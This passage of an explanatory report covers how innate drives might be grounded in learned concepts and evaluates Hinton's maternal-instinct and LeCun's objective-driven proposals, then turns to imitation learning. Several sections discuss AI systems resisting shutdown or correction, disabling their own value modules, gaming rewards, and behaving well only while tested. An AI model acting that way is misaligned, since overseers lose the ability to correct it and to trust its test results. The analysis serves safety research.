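The genome therefore can't produce a fear of death in this way. Turner draws the same conclusion about circuits that would detect thoughts about one's family, being scammed, seeking power or someone's higher status. But he accepts that genes can hard-wire reactions to raw sensations. Signals from the eye enter the brain at predictable places, so a genome could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. He thinks evolution relied on simple parts like this one and on general learning rules, and that people's values grow out of them.

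Concepts might still form in the same relative positions in every brain, with "person" always a certain distance from the areas that detect shapes. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently from those of sighted people. A circuit that relied on the usual location of "person" would miss it, yet blind people care about others too. This is good evidence against a fixed location, but a circuit could find the concept in some other way. Turner at first put the chance of that at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

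The answer matters for AI because engineers might be able to copy whatever evolution did. If evolution produced a way for built-in drives to refer to learned concepts, engineers could look for it. Otherwise, people came to care about each other in some simpler way, which might also work for machines. But evolution's method might work only in brains.

One commenter suggested pointing to a concept with examples. The genome could in effect store ten compressed pictures of trees, and a circuit could search the developed brain for the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten. Ten pictures could be enough to rule out almost all unrelated units. If a network has a million units, and each unrelated unit responds to a random quarter of all pictures, only about one will respond to all ten by chance (1,000,000 ÷ 4¹⁰). But units for leaves would also pass the test, because every picture of a tree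 contains leaves. Similarly, ten pictures of canteen staff wearing aprons would pick out the robot's concept of an apron as readily as its concept of a person.

The commenter thought the method could even pick out death, by describing it as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner replied that the concepts in that description are just as hard to locate, and that such schemes usually fail when someone tries them. The commenter also doubted that the method would keep working for a superintelligence, whose concepts might be very unlike human ones.

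Another commenter argued that evolution never had to search for concepts, because animals were regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it learned partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts were connected to those signals as they formed. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the body's fear response. A later reviewer made the same point and called the post influential but confused. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

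The heritability of values doesn't settle whether genes build circuits that recognise learned concepts such as power. *The heritability of human values* (2022) uses behaviour genetics to criticise the wider theory of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But a gene could make people seek power more by strengthening some simple reward, without building a circuit that recognises power. A commenter on that critique estimated that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

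Turner's argument is strong against direct wiring but much weaker against indirect routes, which most of the replies propose. A designer most needs to know whether such a route can produce a drive that refers to people, or only to some crude sign of them.

### A crude detector that trains a better one

Imprinting shows how an indirect route might work. Goslings imprint between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, nearly always on their mother but sometimes on a boot or a box. Byrnes, who says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply, proposes a mechanism with two parts. The first is a simple image processor, fixed by the genes, that fires at anything roughly mother-like. The second is a *predictor*, a small learning circuit that receives the bird's visual signals. Whenever the image processor fires during those hours, it trains the predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing.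 The training then stops permanently, leaving a circuit that recognises the gosling's own mother. The genome can use this circuit to reward the gosling for staying close to her.

This gets around the grounding problem because the predictor's output is in a known place, even though the concept is not. The designers of a robot could connect a predictor to every unit in its network and let learning find the useful ones. In its simplest form, the learning rule for each connection is

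change in weight = *η* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

where *x* is the unit's activity, *p* is the predictor's output, *y* is 1 if the crude detector is firing and 0 if not, and *η* is the learning rate. Suppose the robot has a unit that is fully active whenever a person is present, and a built-in detector that fires at faces. With *η* at 0.5 and all weights at zero, the weight from the person unit rises to 0.5 after one face, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The designers never had to know which unit it was.

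If the person turns around, the face detector stops firing, although the robot still represents that someone is there. Now *y* is 0, and one more update halves the weight to about 0.44. If the detector keeps training the predictor, the predictor learns not to respond to people whose faces are hidden, just as the detector doesn't. To do better than the detector, the predictor has to learn only at certain times.

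In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) applies this to people. He suggests that the brainstem's crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking all trigger one innate signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Predictors learn which thoughts go with this signal, so eventually the thought of an absent friend can trigger it too.

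In Byrnes's account, the brainstem also controls what the predictors learn from. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If the predictor learned at that moment, it would connect fear with Taylor Swift. So the spider detector first pulls the person's attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while they are attending to what they see. The predictor still responds when the person later imagines a spider, but it doesn't learn from imagining it.

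Sympathy requires recognising a person and responding to how they feel. Byrnes thinks the brain does the second by reusing what it has learned about a person's own feelings. A predictor learns from that person's pleasure and displeasure. When the person looks at someone else, the conspecific signal briefly turns their attention away from their own body, and the predictor responds to how the other person seems to feel. The predictor stops learning for that moment, because otherwise it would learn to ignore other people's pain when the observer's own body is unhurt.

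Byrnes thinks the same circuit can also produce approval reward, because it fires strongly during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about the learner. The circuit can respond to feelings, for which the brainstem has its own signals, but not directly to what someone else is seeing or thinking.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, less confident about the control of attention, and least confident about the particular social instincts he builds from them. In his 2026 preprint of the same work, he still calls it a sketch. Brain damage affects chicks' learned preferences for boxes more than their preference for a stuffed fowl. This is what one would expect if the detector and the predictor were in different parts of the brain, but it doesn't show that one trains the other.

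A commenter on Turner's post distinguished two ways in which a crude detector, such as one for faces, could shape what an agent wants. In the first, the detector helps a learned concept to form, and the drive then responds to that concept. Byrnes's goslings illustrate this. In the second, the drive always responds to the detector itself, and the agent learns about people only because they tend to set it off. Robots of the two kinds would behave in much the same way until their designers removed the face detector. After that, the first could keep valuing people, but the second would no longer get any reward from them.

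### Recognising a word in an unknown alphabet

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn without labels to recognise a concept its designers had chosen. The concept was the word "fnord", from a series of novels whose characters have an innate fear of it. The network received a long sequence of images, each standing for one letter of an English text from Wikipedia, and had to learn to detect the images that spelled the word. It had no information about which letter each image stood for, or whether two images showed the same letter.

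In one version the images were handwritten letters, with capitals and small letters mixed together. In the other, each letter was a category of photograph, so that an apple stood for "a", a bed for "f" and a bus for "n". The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the network could not rely on knowing how pictures are laid out. They built in three pieces of knowledge:

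- a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English (for example, "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time);
- the spelling of the word to detect;
- how often that word would appear in the test.

The network took one image at a time and gave a probability for each of the 26 letters. Let *e*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability it gave to letter *x* for image *i*. The table then predicts the next letter:

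*d*ᵢ₊₁(*y*) = Σₓ P(*y* follows *x*) × *e*ᵢ(*x*)

If the network assigns an image an 80% probability of being a "t", this adds 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 to the predicted probability that the next letter is "h". Training adjusted the network so that these predictions matched its own classification of the next image. A network could achieve this by giving the same answer for every image, so training also rewarded predictions that singled out the correct image from all the others.

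The table distinguishes "l" from "h" by the letters that tend to follow them. Single-letter frequencies would not have been enough, because the two letters are almost equally common in English and a network given only those frequencies could swap them without penalty.

| Test | Chance | Handwritten letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "fnord" | 50% | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Detecting other strings (average of 2,000) | 50% | 99.1% | 83.7% |
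| Detecting "fnord" from single-letter frequencies (better of two methods) | 50% | 69.1% | 56.1% |
| Naming one letter | 3.8% | 82.1% | about 23% |
| Naming one letter, same network trained with labels | 3.8% | 82.3% | 33.4% |

On handwriting, the built-in table was almost as useful as labels. On photographs, the network named few letters correctly but still detected the word fairly well, probably because it could combine evidence from five images. Pickett and colleagues list letter-by-letter progress for only one photograph run, in which the network learned to recognise "n", "o", "r" and "d" more than half the time, but not "f".

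The experiment shows that built-in knowledge can attach to learned concepts without specifying where they are, if it describes how they relate to each other. But the network's 26 outputs corresponded to letters from the start, and training shaped the network to fit the table. A designer could do the same with a new robot, but the result doesn't show how to find a concept in a robot that has already formed its own.

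A drive about human welfare would be far harder to build. English has only 26 letters, and their order follows stable statistics that anyone can count. Pickett and colleagues drew both the table and the experiment's texts from Wikipedia, and did not test the table on other kinds of English. They note that a similar table for 30,000 words would need nearly a billion entries. Nobody has a table of how welfare relates to everything else in a person's life, and the relations would vary between people. A robot would also change those relations by acting, whereas reading a text doesn't change its letters. For example, if people started smiling at the robot to get faster service, smiles would become a worse sign of happiness.

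Training was also unreliable. Single attempts usually got stuck on a wrong assignment of images to letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 networks at a time and kept the one that fitted the table best. A developer could do this in a simulator, but a robot that learned on the job would have only one attempt. The finished system only detected a word and took no action. Pickett and colleagues suggest attaching a reward to the detector, perhaps to give a robot a drive to pick up litter, but they did not try it.

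### When the drive attaches to the wrong thing

A crude detector will sometimes respond to something that isn't a person. Byrnes points out that an innate spider detector would also respond to centipedes and would miss an odd-looking spider that kept still. On its own, such a detector is fairly predictable. It doesn't change, so before installing it, designers can test it on millions of images and list its mistakes.

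Imprinting makes these mistakes much less predictable, because one early mistake can last a lifetime. If ten of a thousand new canteen robots see a mannequin before they see a person, those ten may attend to mannequins for their whole working lives. The designers could not tell which ten from the code, because it is the same in every robot. They could prevent this by controlling what each robot sees during its training period. It would be more serious if the detector failed to recognise people in masks or wheelchairs. The robot might never come to care about them, and tests that used only typical faces would not reveal the fault.

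The predictor can also go wrong after its training has stopped. A commenter on *Symbol grounding and human social instincts* pointed out that the rest of the network keeps learning, so the units that once represented a person may come to represent something else. The predictor would still respond to those units, so the drive would gradually attach to the wrong thing. This may not matter for a gosling, whose mother's appearance hardly changes, but it matters more for a machine that is supposed to keep learning for years and whose representation of a person may change completely.

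Byrnes thought brains might suffer less from this problem than artificial networks do. He considered letting the predictor train itself, so that whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing the mother, it would update towards complete certainty. The predictor might then follow the concept as it moved, or it might gradually become certain about random noise. Designers could prevent the drift by freezing the units that the predictor reads, but the robot could no longer refine that part of its understanding. They could also let the crude detector keep training the predictor, but the predictor would continue to copy the detector's mistakes.

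Drift is hard to predict because it depends on everything the robot learns later, and it may not show in the robot's behaviour until it is far advanced. Designers can look for it by showing the robot the same labelled pictures every month and checking whether the predictor still responds to the people in them. This would catch drift in familiar situations, but not a change in how the robot represents cases the pictures leave out.

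The robot could also learn to trigger the signal without helping anyone. Suppose it earns one point a minute for each smiling face its detector finds. Four contented people at a table earn it four points a minute, while a poster of 50 smiling faces earns it 50 a minute for as long as it keeps looking. A drive connected to a learned predictor should be harder to fool, because the robot can learn that posters aren't people. But the crude detector also responds to posters, so any poster the robot sees during training will teach the predictor to treat posters as smiling people.

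The predictor has to respond to thoughts if the robot is to act on behalf of people who aren't in the room, but this creates another shortcut, because the robot could get reward just by imagining them. In Byrnes's model, daydreams don't retrain the predictor, but they can still trigger it. Turner thinks the genome can't build a circuit that detects when people are thinking about manipulating their own reward. He finds it puzzling that most people don't want to manipulate it, and he leaves the question open in his post.

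Designers can predict which shortcuts exist by studying the detector, but they can't easily predict whether a robot will take one. A robot that plans by imagining results and scoring them with its predictor might give a room full of posters a low score, because nobody is in the room. But a robot that repeats whatever earned it reward would keep staring at a poster once it found one.

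## Proposals to build in care for humans and submission to them

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, want to build regard for people into machines, although nobody has shown how to reliably direct such a drive at people. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants future machines to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. LeCun wants machines that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within hardwired limits that include submission and empathy.

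### A mother controlled by her baby

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, because both help with almost any task. He therefore doubts that people can keep a much more intelligent machine subservient. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

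Hinton wants people to have the kind of hold over machines that a baby has over its mother. A baby can't force or outwit its mother, but he said in a talk in Tenerife in October 2026 that its crying can determine what she does, because her instinct pushes her to respond (covered in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). He has also said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). Being unable to fire an AI would be a real loss of control, since firing an assistant is one way to correct a bad one.

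A machine that could rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. Hinton said in Las Vegas that most caring machines wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he added that most mothers would never switch off their maternal instincts, even to make life easier, because they know it would harm the child. In Tenerife he said that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but not wish to lose the instinct that keeps her awake.

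Hinton does not know how to build such a machine. In Toronto in spring 2026, BetaKit reported, he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In Tenerife he said that people don't yet know how to share the planet with superior intelligences without risking a loss of control. As well as proposing built-in care, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

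### LeCun's planning machine

LeCun has worked out more of the machinery. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans by imagining the results of its actions and scoring them:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, *s*[0].
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on.
3. A world model predicts the state after each action, *s*[*t* + 1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
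4. A cost module gives each predicted state a score for discomfort, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it has a cheap plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

The score for a state combines two kinds of cost:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ IC*ᵢ*(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TC*ⱼ*(*s*)

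The IC terms are the *intrinsic cost*, which designers hardwire to measure discomfort in the state itself. The TC terms are the *critic*, a trainable part that predicts the future intrinsic cost. The weights *u* and *v* set how much each term counts. To train the critic, the agent recalls a past state and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time afterwards, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded costs. Suppose the canteen robot's intrinsic cost rises when hot soup lands on someone. After a few spills in training, the critic will assign a cost to carrying a full pot down a crowded aisle, before any soup spills. The robot can then avoid the aisle without simulating every possible accident.

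The intrinsic cost is an innate drive in this report's sense. LeCun's examples include equivalents of pain and hunger, curiosity, pleasure in people's company and praise, and displeasure when they are in pain. He prefers objectives to preprogrammed behaviours because an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it when its surroundings change. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

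The agent's behaviour could still drift even if the intrinsic cost never changed. A module called the configurator adjusts the weights for each task. A guardrail with a weight near zero would hardly affect the plan. LeCun warns that complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails. Designers could set minimum weights, but he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into steps.

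Because planning is slow, LeCun also suggests training a fast policy, or habit, to reproduce the planner's actions. This policy acts without using the world model or the cost function. If the robot learned a quick route across the canteen while the room was empty, the habit might take it through a crowd at the same speed. Designers would still need a way to interrupt the habit, such as the safety filters that check each action before it reaches the motors.

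### What a machine wants and what it may do

In a LinkedIn response to Hinton's speech, LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*). He would hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He calls this *objective-driven AI*, with submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails. He would also add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

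The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. He restricts the goals a machine may pursue, while Hinton relies on the machine caring about people. If the manager told the canteen robot to stop, LeCun's machine would stop because it had to submit. Hinton's would stop only if it judged that stopping was good for people, as a mother might put down a knife when her child screamed but keep combing the child's hair. If a customer started choking and nobody gave an order, Hinton's machine would help. LeCun's would help only if its empathy guardrail required it to act as well as to avoid doing harm.

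LeCun's 2022 formula makes his restrictions less strict than they sound, because it adds guardrails to the robot's other objectives, so a gain on those objectives can outweigh the risk of harm. Suppose hitting someone carries a penalty of 100 points and a shortcut saves 2 points by getting plates to the dishwasher sooner. If taking the shortcut carries a 1% chance of hitting someone, the expected penalty is 1 point, so the robot takes it. A strict limit would instead reject every plan above some level of risk and let the robot choose the best remaining plan. His 2025 wording suggests a strict limit, but designers would still have to choose the level, since a robot that accepted no risk at all could never move near people.

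LeCun and Hinton also disagree about where the danger comes from. LeCun (2019) argues in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and therefore no impulse to dominate. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on evolution, because a machine has a reason to resist being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun's own list of drives weakens his position, because a robot that feels something like hunger when its battery runs low has another reason to resist being unplugged.

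In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes thinks LeCun's design could lead to kind and controllable machines, but only if someone works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. The obvious method is to have people label video of the robot's surroundings for signs such as joy, praise and pain, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze it. Byrnes expects a planner to search for situations that this network wrongly scores as excellent. For example, it might edit films of happy people until some odd visual texture produced an enormous score. The critic could also misjudge unfamiliar plans, and the planner would find those errors too.

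### Mammalian values as a starting point

Nearly a decade before Hinton's speech, *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposed a broader set of animal drives as a foundation for AI. The paper divides human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the first part, it uses seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven identify as common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

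Sarma and Hay want an AI to start with a rough model of human values based on these systems and refine it by watching what people do. It could do this through *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Sarma and Hay expect an agent with a good starting model to need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. For instance, a household robot might work out that the family cat is nutritious without realising that the family loves it. A robot that began by expecting mammals to form attachments would be more likely to understand the cat's place in the family.

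The mammalian core is an innate prior when it serves as a model of people, and rage and fear belong in it because people feel both. But Sarma and Hay also describe it as the AI's own initial motivational system, which would make it a set of drives. Knowing that people get angry can help a robot avoid provoking them, but a drive for rage may lead it to attack them. Sarma and Hay's case for building the core into a machine's motives is therefore much weaker than their case for using it to understand people.

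Designers could build in only care, as Hinton suggests, but care on its own might not produce a mother's behaviour, because in animals the seven systems work together. In Sarma and Hay's account, grief at separation drives young animals towards others, which stimulates care, and seeking drives a mother to find food for her young. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text without a built-in mammalian core, though learning what people value doesn't make a machine share those values.

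Sarma and Hay also distinguish *anthropomorphic bias*, the assumption that an AI will resemble people by default, from *anthropomorphic design*, which means deliberately making it resemble them. Hinton proposes the second, so his critics can ask whether anyone could build a machine that resembles a mother, but they can't refute him by pointing out that today's machines are nothing like one.

### Care without a body

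According to Boran, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a machine could at best simulate caring, because maternal instincts in people depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Sarma and Hay also associate care in mammals with the hormone oxytocin and a region of the hypothalamus.

These mechanisms matter for control only through their effects on behaviour. According to illuminem, maternal behaviour begins when the response of an animal's reward circuits to infants switches from aversion to attraction. A programmer could build the same kind of switch into a machine's reward without hormones. LeCun expects his machines to have equivalents of emotions. Pain and pleasure would come from the intrinsic cost, and fear or elation from the critic's predictions. Whether such a machine would feel anything is separate from whether it would protect people.

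*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry isn't the only obstacle, because real care depends on emotions that both sides feel, whereas simulated emotion is often strategic. This is a more serious problem for safety, because a robot that cares strategically will stop when caring no longer benefits it, like the robot that said thank you only while its trainer was there. A robot with a drive that responded to people's welfare would still have a reason to care.

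Testers would struggle to tell a robot that cared about people from one that cared only strategically. In Tenerife, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. The strategic robot would have reason to do this, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that Hinton's proposal had worked.

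### Whose babies?

Animal mothers don't care for every infant or under all conditions. Panksepp's care system mainly directs care toward an animal's own young, and mothers in some species abandon or kill offspring when food is short. The switch from aversion to attraction also implies that the same animal may avoid infants at one time and nurse them at another. Hinton told Zhao that a machine's care should be unconditional, which goes well beyond what most animal mothers provide.

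Designers don't have to copy the limits of parental instinct. Evolution favoured mothers who spent scarce food on the young most likely to survive, and a machine needn't face that choice. LeCun also points out that parental instincts spill over, so that people and many other animals protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A drive that evolved for one kind of creature can therefore extend to another, as it would need to in a machine that cared for people. But people also eat lambs despite feeling tenderly towards them, so the extended instinct doesn't guarantee protection.

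The more conditions of real motherhood designers remove, the less they can learn from real mothers about how a caring machine would behave. A machine that cared for eight billion people equally, as if each were its baby, would often have to choose between them, and it could behave very differently from a real mother. If instead each machine treated only its owner as its baby, it might defend that person fiercely against everyone else. Hinton hopes countries will cooperate on caring AI because they all want AI to support people rather than replace them, but each country might still prefer a machine that cared most about its own citizens.

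### When a caring machine knows better

A baby's control over its mother, Hinton's only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, is quite limited. Babies influence what their mothers attend to, but seldom decide what their mothers do. Crying may bring a bottle, a bath or an unwelcome dose of medicine. Caring for a child can also mean overruling it, as when a mother takes scissors away from a toddler.

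Hinton concedes much of this. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission made this essential, but that if it were much smarter than people, it would often take control anyway, because that is how to get things done. He also imagines asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. This understanding would protect people only if the AI cared what they wanted, and Hinton says that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given.

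Good parents also give children more freedom as they grow up, and Hinton claimed on a slide in Toronto that caring AIs would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". A machine could learn to value people's independence as part of their welfare. But parents give children more freedom largely because they become more capable. People would not catch up with a superintelligence, and its reasons for overruling them might grow stronger every year.

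LeCun's submission guardrail addresses this problem, since a submissive machine would return the scissors if told to. But submission and empathy can conflict. If a manager orders the canteen robot to serve a dish with peanuts to someone with an allergy, submission requires it to obey, while empathy requires it to refuse. The designers have to decide in advance which guardrail takes priority, or let the weights determine this. They also have to specify whom the robot should obey, because the customer may give a different order, and a strictly submissive robot would carry out even harmful orders from the person in charge.

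### A fixed cost that depends on changing predictions

LeCun's cost module relies on a model of the world, as the water tank's shield does, so even a perfect guardrail can let a dangerous plan through when the prediction is wrong. In the earlier example, the robot took a shortcut with a 1% chance of hitting someone because the expected cost of 1 point was less than the 2 points it saved. If the true chance was 10%, the expected cost was 10 points, and a robot with an accurate world model would have rejected the plan. A strict limit on risk would fail in the same way if the robot underestimated the risk.

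The agent replans after every action or two, which should help it correct errors that show up in time. For example, the robot can stop once it sees someone step out from behind the door. But replanning can't help after the robot has let go of a pot of boiling soup. It also helps little with abstract concepts. Designers can check a simple rule about knives and arms fairly well because it can rely on direct measurements of distance and speed. Empathy needs a representation of other people's feelings, which brings back the grounding problem and the risk of drift.

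Hinton's proposal has the same weakness, because a loving mother with false beliefs about medicine can poison her child. Unlike a bare rule, care gives a machine a reason to improve its predictions about people's welfare. But a caring machine also acts on those predictions in many more situations than one told only to clear tables.

### Mothers, managers and governments

Boran calls the maternal image sexist, though she accepts that Hinton may not have intended this. She objects that it treats care as feminine, self-sacrifice as natural for women, and mothers as the people who take responsibility by default. Rogelberg, a reporter, interprets Hinton's plan as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity, though Hinton did not use that phrase himself. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether a maternal instinct exists.

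The technical idea doesn't depend on the image of a mother. Hinton could say "parent" or "carer", and LeCun already speaks of parental instincts. Even if women have no single inborn maternal instinct, many people of both sexes care strongly for children, which shows that a more capable agent can put a less capable one first. It doesn't show that designers can install such care as one component.

Boran's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that people find the metaphor appealing because they lack an engineering solution, and that it distracts them from the small and privileged group that builds these systems. She would rather have governance and accountability. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, also rejected Hinton's framing. As zhangxinyue (2025) reports, she wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and agency" and says that nobody should ever have to give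 up their dignity to a tool.

Li's standard shows what a well-kept baby's life lacks, but not how to make a powerful machine respect that standard. Governance could force developers to test their machines and stop unsafe ones, but people would still have to decide what to build. Hinton supports both maternal instincts and government oversight with independent evaluators, and the two are compatible. Oversight is most useful while people can still enforce it, and built-in care would matter most if they no longer could.

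### Does a machine that wants to keep its values keep them?

Hinton's claim that a caring machine would stay caring depends on how the machine evaluates changes to itself. For example, a canteen robot's care module might assign a penalty of 5 points for each unhappy customer, and the robot might be able to edit its code so that the module always reports zero. The robot expects 10 unhappy customers a day if it leaves the module alone and 20 if it makes this edit.

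| Way of judging the edit | Daily cost if it keeps the module | Daily cost if it disables the module |
|---|---|---|
| What the present module thinks of each future | 50 | 100 |
| What the module will report at the time | 50 | 0 |

A robot that judges by its present values will keep the module, as Hinton says a mother would, but one that tries to minimise the module's future readings will disable it. LeCun's design has elements of both. It evaluates imagined futures with the present module, which he calls the intrinsic cost, but its critic learns to predict that module's later readings, so a critic that could predict the effects of tampering might favour it. This may be why LeCun wants to protect the intrinsic cost from outside modification as well as from learning, though that protection fails once the machine can edit its own code.

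Even a machine that judges by its present values could lose them without choosing to. Its idea of what counts as a person or as harm could drift without the machine ever facing a decision about it. It might also make mistakes when rewriting itself. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving its care, the chance that care survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful machine would test its successors, but it would have to predict how a more intelligent successor would behave. Someone could also steal the machine and retrain it, regardless of what the machine wanted.

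Hinton says only that *most* caring machines would want to keep the instinct. If 1% of a thousand independently trained machines dropped it, ten would no longer care about people, and they might gain an advantage by devoting no resources to people's welfare. In Toronto he said that caring AIs would be people's only protection against rogue ones. That protection works only if the caring machines stay strong enough to win, and wanting to keep their values does not guarantee that they will.

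A machine that cared about people in slightly the wrong way, perhaps by valuing their comfort far above their freedom, would also resist correction, and might believe that the correction would hurt them. The more firmly a machine holds on to its values, the more its designers need to get them right the first time. LeCun's submission guardrail could require a machine to let people correct its care. Hinton's comparison offers no equivalent, because babies can't correct their mothers' values.

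## Learning a skill by copying a demonstrator

Hinton's and LeCun's proposals both depend on someone writing down the goals a machine should pursue. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead. For example, a canteen worker can show a robot how to clear a table.

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. After the worker has steered the robot through the task many times, training adjusts the policy to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, by minimising

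Σ log(1 / π(*a* | *x*))

over all recorded steps, where π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to command *a* after observation *x*. Suppose the worker met a chair in the aisle ten times, and steered left eight times and right twice. A policy that goes left with probability *p* gives those ten choices a probability of *p*⁸(1 − *p*)². This is highest at *p* = 0.8, where it is about seven times as high as at *p* = 0.5. The clone therefore copies the worker's habits, including how much they vary. Developers use the same formula to train language models on text, with the next word in place of the next command.

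Cloning seems to offer all four kinds of control, provided the robot behaves like the worker even in situations that nobody recorded. Designers can predict what the robot will do because they have watched the worker do it. The robot doesn't have to explore at random, so it is easier to keep within limits while it learns. Designers can correct it by recording new demonstrations. It also has no reward to obtain in ways they didn't intend. The robot that kept opening and closing the dishwasher door did so because this earned it points, whereas a clone would do it only if the worker did.

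### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and in the situations that came up in the demonstrations, the clone picks a wrong command with probability *ε*. One wrong command can put the robot somewhere the worker never took it, perhaps with its arm too far to the left and a plate starting to tilt. The recordings contain nothing about what to do there, so in the worst case every later command is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is roughly

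*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard limit as *εT*². If each bad step costs at most one point, a clone with an error rate of 0.001 can lose up to 10 points more than the demonstrator over 100 steps. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, it would lose about *εT*, or 0.1. The larger figure is a worst case, but researchers have constructed problems in which the loss really does grow with the square of *T*.

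An agent that learns by copying may not improve with more recordings of good performance. Ross and colleagues used laps driven by a person to train a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The controller kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help, because the person drove almost the same lap every time and never had to recover from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so the recordings never showed what to do when Mario was already touching an obstacle.

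Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it gets itself into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. Mario travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 or so units per stage and did much better than the clone.

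With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the canteen robot puts a fork in the wrong tray, the worker can move it, so *u* is about 1 and the limit is 0.1, as it would be if mistakes didn't compound. If the robot pours soup over a customer, the worker can't undo the damage. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the limit goes back up to 10. Corrections therefore help most when mistakes are easy to undo. The two limits also use error rates from different situations. With DAgger, *ε* is the error rate in situations the robot gets itself into, which may be harder than those in the worker's demonstrations.

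The robot also has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them. This did no harm in a game that put the kart back on the track after each fall. In a canteen, the worker could hold the controls for part of each early round. DAgger allows this, and it slightly improved the results in Mario. But the data then contain fewer of the robot's own mistakes, which it needs to learn from.

### When plain copying is enough

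Researchers long took the *εT*² limit as a reason to expect plain cloning to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this isn't inevitable. The older analysis starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues ask instead how many demonstrations a clone needs, and prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, its loss compared with the demonstrator is at most

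8*R* × log(2|Π|/*δ*) / *n*

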